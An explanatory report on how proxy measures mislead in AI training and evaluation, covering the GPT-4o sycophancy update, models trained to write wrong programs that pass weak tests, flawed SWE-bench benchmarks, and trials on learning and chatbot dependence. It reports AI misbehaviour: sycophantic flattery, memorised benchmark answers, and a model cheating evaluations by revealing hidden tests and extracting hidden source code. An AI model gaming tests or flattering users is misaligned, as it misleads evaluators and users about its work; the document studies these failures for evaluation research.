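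The simulation made some of this easier than it would be in reality. The descriptions of the 2% hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their other scenarios is unrealistic. The booking result is more convincing because any user who can't see the error, not just an unusual one, might reward a false confirmation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

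OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

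A small change in weights can switch training from favouring frank answers to favouring flattering ones. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 8. If user ratings are added with a weight of 0.4, the frank answer scores 8.6 and the flattering one 8.2. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 9.8 to 9.4. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its own.

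OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal as the new reward, so it was a poor check on a model that had learned to earn good ratings. Similarly, the original test in Texarkana would have been a poor check on pupils who had learned its answers. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

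OpenAI's account is an early self-assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI also says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

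### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. They chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though the model had never encountered those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58% but was easier for the evaluator to reject. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

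Some of this may again be due to the set-up. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The token limit could have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun the programming experiment, so the size of any effect from the set-up is unknown.

A careful developer would use far more than two tests, which would catch more errors. But if the reward is only 1 or 0, a wrong program that passes still earns the same reward as a correct one. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, 5% are wrong but pass, and 85% fail. If training makes every passing program more likely by the same factor until no failures remain, 67% of attempts will be correct and 33% will be wrong but pass. The pass rate rises from 15% to 100%, which exaggerates the improvement, although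 correct programs do become more than six times as common.

On a harder problem, perhaps only 0.1% of attempts are correct and 5% are wrong but pass the tests. The same training would again bring the pass rate to 100%, but only 2% of programs would be correct. Real training may not keep these proportions, because the model may find new ways to pass that are easier than solving the problem. Still, the example suggests that test-based rewards are most misleading on problems the model can rarely solve.

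### Real gains from imperfect rewards

The same experiments show that optimising a proxy can bring large improvements. In the corrected story task, a general reward model trained on people's preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points, although it was not built to judge those stories. In the traffic simulation, optimising average speed halved total commuting time when the χ² penalty kept the cars close to ordinary driving. Without the penalty, optimising it made commuting time 25 times worse.

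Reward hacking is not inevitable. A study by Pan and co-authors, cited by Skalse and colleagues, tested deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators far less often. In their programming task, this meant rewarding programs for passing all the tests instead of the two simplest.

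In practice, it is hard to know when to stop optimizing. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer who watched only the proxy could not have seen that the answers were getting worse. Real developers have no gold model, but they can give experts unlimited time to check a small sample of answers. This is too expensive to do for every answer in training but may be affordable occasionally.

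## Evaluating AI systems by completed tasks

Developers also use automatic checks to score finished AI systems. Buyers and forecasters then read the scores as a sign of how much useful work a system can do.

### How a completion benchmark grades an agent

An agent is a language model that can act on a computer, for instance by editing files and running programs. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, tests agents on software repair using problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In such projects, users report bugs as "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code as "pull requests". The project's maintainers review each pull request and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

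Each SWE-bench problem pairs an old issue with the pull request that fixed it. Grading works as follows:

1. Give the agent the text of the issue and a copy of the project as it was before the fix.
2. Let the agent edit the code and submit a solution.
3. Run two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, which guards against damage to other features.
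4. Count the problem as solved only if every test passes. The agent's score, or pass rate, is the share of problems it solves.

SWE-bench's tests run quickly and need no human reviewer. But the tests for the bug itself come from the original pull request, whose author wrote them to check one particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that also works. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of coding ability.

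### Tests that reject good code or accept bad code

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the share higher. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems even if the other 362 are all sound.

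The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that fixed the bug but gave its function another name would fail. In another problem, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one.

An agent that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably relying on memory for some of them. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI probed models from three companies,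 and each reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix from the problem's identification number alone. Scores were therefore distorted both by strict tests, which lowered them, and by remembered answers, which raised them.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, this harder benchmark from the company Scale AI has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, engineers counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). *SWE-bench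 Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed some of the broken ones, equal to at least 8% of the benchmark on the lower count and 14% on the engineers' count. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Other broken tasks have unstated requirements, which models may have guessed. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

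The way auditors choose problems affects which faults they find. The SWE-bench Verified audit started from problems that a model often failed, so it was much better suited to finding tests that reject correct code than tests that accept incorrect code. The benchmark may therefore have more lenient tests than the audit suggests.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Even perfect tests would check only what a program does, but maintainers also care whether the next programmer can understand it. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic grading with a full review of the same work. It gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Human developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue.

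The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, each for a different issue, and judged none ready to merge. The table shows what was wrong with them.

| Problem | Among 11 that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
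| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests did reasonably well at what they were designed to measure, since only one of the four passing attempts had a fault in its main function. But passing the tests hardly helped predict whether an attempt had any of the other four problems. Passing work could still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish it, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole job.

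METR warns against relying on the exact numbers from such a small sample. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers did not maintain either project.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study that did use maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each fix. The AI-written fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. To correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

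On average, the adjusted score was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. Some rejected fixes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem.

A newer model can improve a lot on the benchmark without producing many more fixes that maintainers would accept. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many fixes went from failing the tests to passing them, but maintainers rejected most of these for poor code quality, so the share they would merge barely rose. METR also found some evidence that the maintainers' score was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. This difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrank when METR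 looked only at models that were the best of their time.

METR also had maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject a correct fix, whereas METR counted correct fixes that the tests had rejected. Many agents that failed an unfair test may have written bad code anyway. With only 27 issues in the sample, the true rate could also be almost 20%.

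The agents may still be capable of writing acceptable code, since each had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The gap therefore matters less to a manager who plans to have someone read the code and send it back than to one who plans to merge whatever passes. METR still regards benchmarks as useful evidence for comparing models.

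### Three time horizons for one model

A benchmark score also depends on what its designers do about cheating. METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

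| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The upper end of the interval for discarded attempts, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

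A model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can vary widely with how evaluators count cheating, partly because there are few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Suppose five tasks each take a person 20 hours, and a model solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator discards the three cheating attempts. The estimated horizon could therefore be well below, well above or exactly 20 hours.

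METR usually counts cheating as failure. This avoids crediting the model for work it did not do, but may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts can bias the result the other way. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding them removes tasks it would otherwise have failed and makes the estimated horizon too long.

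METR concluded from other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A merged pull request is closer to useful software than a solved benchmark problem is, but a company can turn the number of merged pull requests into a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

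The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

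Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Developers can easily meet such a target by splitting each change into smaller ones, but apparently they did not. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence against gaming, but they can't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

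The extra code also needed reviewing. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. Merging an unreviewed change counted as much towards the target as merging a carefully reviewed one.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

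If the earlier figures describe early 2025, roughly nine times as many pull requests were going without any human review by the end.

The available measures showed no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, the merge rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how easy the new code was to maintain.

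The firm was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimated increase in older ones was 12% and not statistically significant.

Evidence from open-source projects is more reassuring about review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost no changes without review, whoever wrote them. Among projects that do skip reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes were, so maintainers seem to focus their reviews on riskier changes.

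Merge speed is a poor substitute for such information. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than human ones, possibly in part because people give some agents simpler jobs. At the firm with the target, He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

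### From written code to released software

The firm's records stop at the merge, but software helps customers only after a company releases it and people use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more of this process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

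The gain shrinks at nearly every stage. The table shows the increases for two kinds of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved batch of changes.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
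| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of each generation of tools and report that commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The gap between commits and releases is slightly exaggerated, because the commit figure includes commits by agents that work unsupervised and cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%.

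Developers may adopt new tools just as they enter a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, and Docker, a non-AI programming tool. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker's effect was about 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

They explain the shrinking gain by bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and more of one can't easily replace the other. Twice as much code is of limited use if nobody has time to review it. Their estimates for autocomplete fit a model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. In the standard form of this model, if the output of one stage is multiplied by *m* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next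 stage is multiplied by

(0.75 · m⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

For autocomplete, *m* is 3.28 at the first stage, since lines of code rose by 228%. Applying the formula five times predicts increases of 55% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases. These predictions are quite close to the measured values. If a tool could write unlimited code but help with nothing else, files would rise by only 59% and releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents do better because they also help with later stages.

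Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. It has two adjustable numbers and five stages to match, so a good fit is only modest support for it. The way output is counted may also explain part of the pattern. AI tools tend to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines. A release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release, so the smaller gain at the final stage may understate what users received.

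### Bottlenecks, delays and demand

Demirer and colleagues also looked for an effect on consumers in four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared from 2025, with the sharpest increases on the App Store and among Chrome extensions. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, also reports no corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews.

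The new apps could be valuable even though usage is flat. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so an excellent new app may mostly take users from an older one, and the benefit would be better apps rather than more use. Demirer and colleagues considered this possibility but found little support for it, because the share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience had risen. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

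Some of the shortfall may be due to delay. The effect on releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks after adoption, and three months is a short time for an unknown app to find users. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, so a firm like the one with the pull request target could double its useful output without affecting these figures.

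Demirer suggests in Eastwood's article that companies respond to bottlenecks by moving people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. The firm that He and colleagues studied instead gave much of its reviewing to AI. This removes a constraint if the AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, but otherwise it removes a check on the software. The number of merged pull requests would rise either way, so a manager would have to look at defects and service failures over the following months to find out which had happened.

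## What happens to people whose tasks AI completes

A programmer who asks AI to write software may be unable to explain how it works, even when it works perfectly for customers. A count of finished tasks doesn't measure what the person understands, their wellbeing a month later, or whether they still make their own decisions. Researchers have run randomised trials on learning and wellbeing, but the main evidence on judgement comes from conversation records with no comparison group.

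### Practice grades and exam grades

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. It ran for four 90-minute sessions at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Others used GPT Tutor, which had prompts designed to protect learning, and a control group had no AI. The researchers then tested the students without AI.

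| Tool used in practice | Practice grades, against no AI | Later grades without AI, against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | little or no loss |

These are relative changes, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 in the exam would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base.

A developer who saw only the practice grades would conclude that both tools helped. The grades correctly rank GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but they also rank GPT Base above no AI, which is wrong. They also exaggerate the benefit of GPT Tutor, whose users more than doubled their practice grades with no reported gain in what they could do alone.

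Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the same students score much higher on assignments when AI is available than in supervised exams without it. The control group is essential for judging whether this gap shows that AI harms learning, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and how much they matter to the student. Many students already did better on homework than in exams before chatbots existed.

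### Giving up without help

Students who rely on AI may practise less and may also become less willing to struggle with a problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with adults recruited online in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. Some were randomly assigned an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve or skip. A second experiment used a similar design with more people.

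| Result on the last three problems | After practice with AI | After practice without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Skipped, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Solved, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped, second experiment | 10% | 7% |

During practice, the AI group had solved more problems and skipped fewer, so a developer's figures would have pointed the other way.

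Liu and colleagues' first experiment probably overstates the harm. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

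In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, these results don't establish that getting answers does harm or that asking for hints doesn't. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, even though neither group had help with the practice problems. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

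Participants attempted the final problems only minutes after losing access to the assistant, and their pay did not depend on getting them right. Some may have done worse because they were annoyed rather than less able. Liu and colleagues report similar harm in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, but sessions of 10 to 15 minutes can't show what happens after months of use.

### Learning a programming library

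Employers may care whether new staff still learn their trade when AI completes their tasks. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, most of them working professionals, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

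All 26 people who had AI finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 who didn't. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm could be small or very large.

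The contrast was even sharper in a pilot with 20 people, where 90% of the AI group finished in time, compared with 60% of the control group, but the AI group again did much worse on the quiz. Python syntax problems unrelated to Trio caused many of the control group's delays, so the researchers added syntax hints before the main trial.

The largest gap in the main trial was on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned by solving them. Programmers are likely to keep needing debugging skills, because somebody has to find the faults in AI-written code that passes its tests. Forgetting the exact name of a Trio function would matter much less, since a programmer can look it up.

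Participants without AI said they had learned more, which matches the quiz results. But both groups reported high enjoyment, so a satisfaction score based on enjoyment would have missed the difference in learning.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
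| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33% on the quiz, compared with 69% for the twelve in the bottom three. In a log of completed tasks, they would all look equally successful. Completion time would not reliably distinguish them either, since the people who asked only about concepts were as quick as those who gradually handed over the work.

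As with the fraction problems, nobody assigned these habits at random. Programmers who understand concurrency well may both ask better questions and do better on the quiz. The researchers also knew the scores when they divided the habits into good and bad ones, which makes the difference between them look clearer than it would in a new sample. The trial is good evidence that access to this assistant reduced learning on average, but much weaker evidence that telling people to ask for explanations would prevent that reduction.

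### Trials in which AI improved learning

GPT Tutor shows that harm isn't inevitable, and other trials have found gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. The difference between ChatGPT's help and the human tutors' help was not statistically significant, but a trial of that size could miss a moderate difference, so "equivalent" is a little strong.

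Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested a model adapted for teaching on 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message before it went out and approved 76.4% with at most two characters changed. Pupils tutored by the supervised AI did at least as well as those chatting with human tutors on every learning outcome measured. The approval rate and the learning results were therefore both favourable, but the trial doesn't show how pupils would have done if they had received the remaining quarter of the messages unedited. The trial was also small and exploratory, and Google developed the model being tested.

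In the largest trial in this group, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in ordinary university courses over three semesters. They helped instructors build their own AI tools, such as tutors that gave practice questions, coaches that replied with questions instead of answers, and simulated clients for students to interview. A lottery decided which classes used their tools immediately and which waited a term. The researchers compared how much exam scores changed from earlier years in each group, using only exams that students took without AI.

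| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores without AI | +0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |
| Engagement, such as attendance or homework completed | −0.07 | −0.35 to 0.20 |
| Satisfaction, from course evaluations | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.10 |

An increase of 0.32 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. A university that judged the tools by engagement or course evaluations would have missed this gain and might have dropped the tools. The error in Turkey was the opposite, because practice grades suggested a gain for students who had learned less.

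In a survey about the AI tools, about 16 times as many students said the AI had improved their experience of the course as said it had made it worse. But the comparison between classes showed no rise in satisfaction with the courses. Fewer than half of the students invited answered the survey, and those who disliked the tools may have been less likely to respond.

Li and colleagues say their results contradict earlier findings of harm, but the two trials, both of which involved Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, tested different things. GPT Base was an ordinary chatbot, while most instructors in the university trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Both results can be right if AI helps students when it adds practice and harms them when it replaces it. That would also explain why GPT Tutor did little damage.

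That explanation is plausible but untested, because the university trial was too small to show which designs worked. Its learning result comes from 44 class-terms (one class in one term), mostly in applied science and mathematics, and the interval includes very small gains. The instructors who designed the tools presumably also set many of the exams, so some of the improvement could come from students practising the kinds of questions those instructors set. Students most often praised the tools for help with practice and exam preparation.

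### Loneliness and dependence on chatbots

People also use chatbots for company. A developer can easily measure how often they return and how many messages they send, but not whether they are less lonely as a result.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as use that a person struggles to control.

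The study randomised the kind of chatbot (text or one of two voices) and the kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Neither had a statistically significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on average, whichever version they had. A developer who judged the product by usage would have counted these heavy users as its greatest success.

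The trial didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so it can't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. Suppose someone's closest friend moves away. She is lonelier and has more free evenings, so she talks to the chatbot more. Her loneliness and usage would rise together even if the chatbot had no effect on her or helped a little. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by giving a daily limit to people chosen at random.

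The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed people. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included such a group. They assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes things like a sense of belonging.

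This result is reassuring about brief daily use over three weeks, though a simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It is also weak evidence about people who seek out a companion chatbot and spend hours a day with it, since these participants were doing a paid task.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. Their measure of the size of the impact counted help and harm equally, so a person who said the chatbot had greatly improved her friendships got the same score as one who said it had greatly damaged them. The study also didn't randomise how humanlike people thought the chatbot was.

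### Delegating decisions and beliefs

A person can feel well and still let a chatbot decide what they believe or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, list Anthropic as their affiliation.

A person counts as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless it has one of these effects. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered by this definition, and the same is presumably true of a programmer who never learns the Python library Trio.

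A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment:

1. A small AI model discards conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks. These are distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgements for the user, and taking over personal decisions or actions.
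3. If a rating is moderate or severe, the model also looks for signs that the harm occurred, such as the user regretting a message that the assistant wrote.

The most common severe risk was the potential to distort users' beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In some of these, Claude had confirmed users' elaborate theories that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer. The researchers also found signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with a user's values in 0.018%. They found no clear cases of a user adopting a distorted value judgement.

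The problem was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The study found little sign of a problem in most of what people asked Claude to do.

These rates depend on the accuracy of an AI model's ratings. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so the true rate of severe cases could differ quite a lot from 0.076%.

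### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained a model on these ratings without correcting for this would reward such conversations. OpenAI's use of similar ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in much the same way.

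A more careful reward might not solve this. The researchers used invented prompts to test a reward model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more potential for disempowerment.

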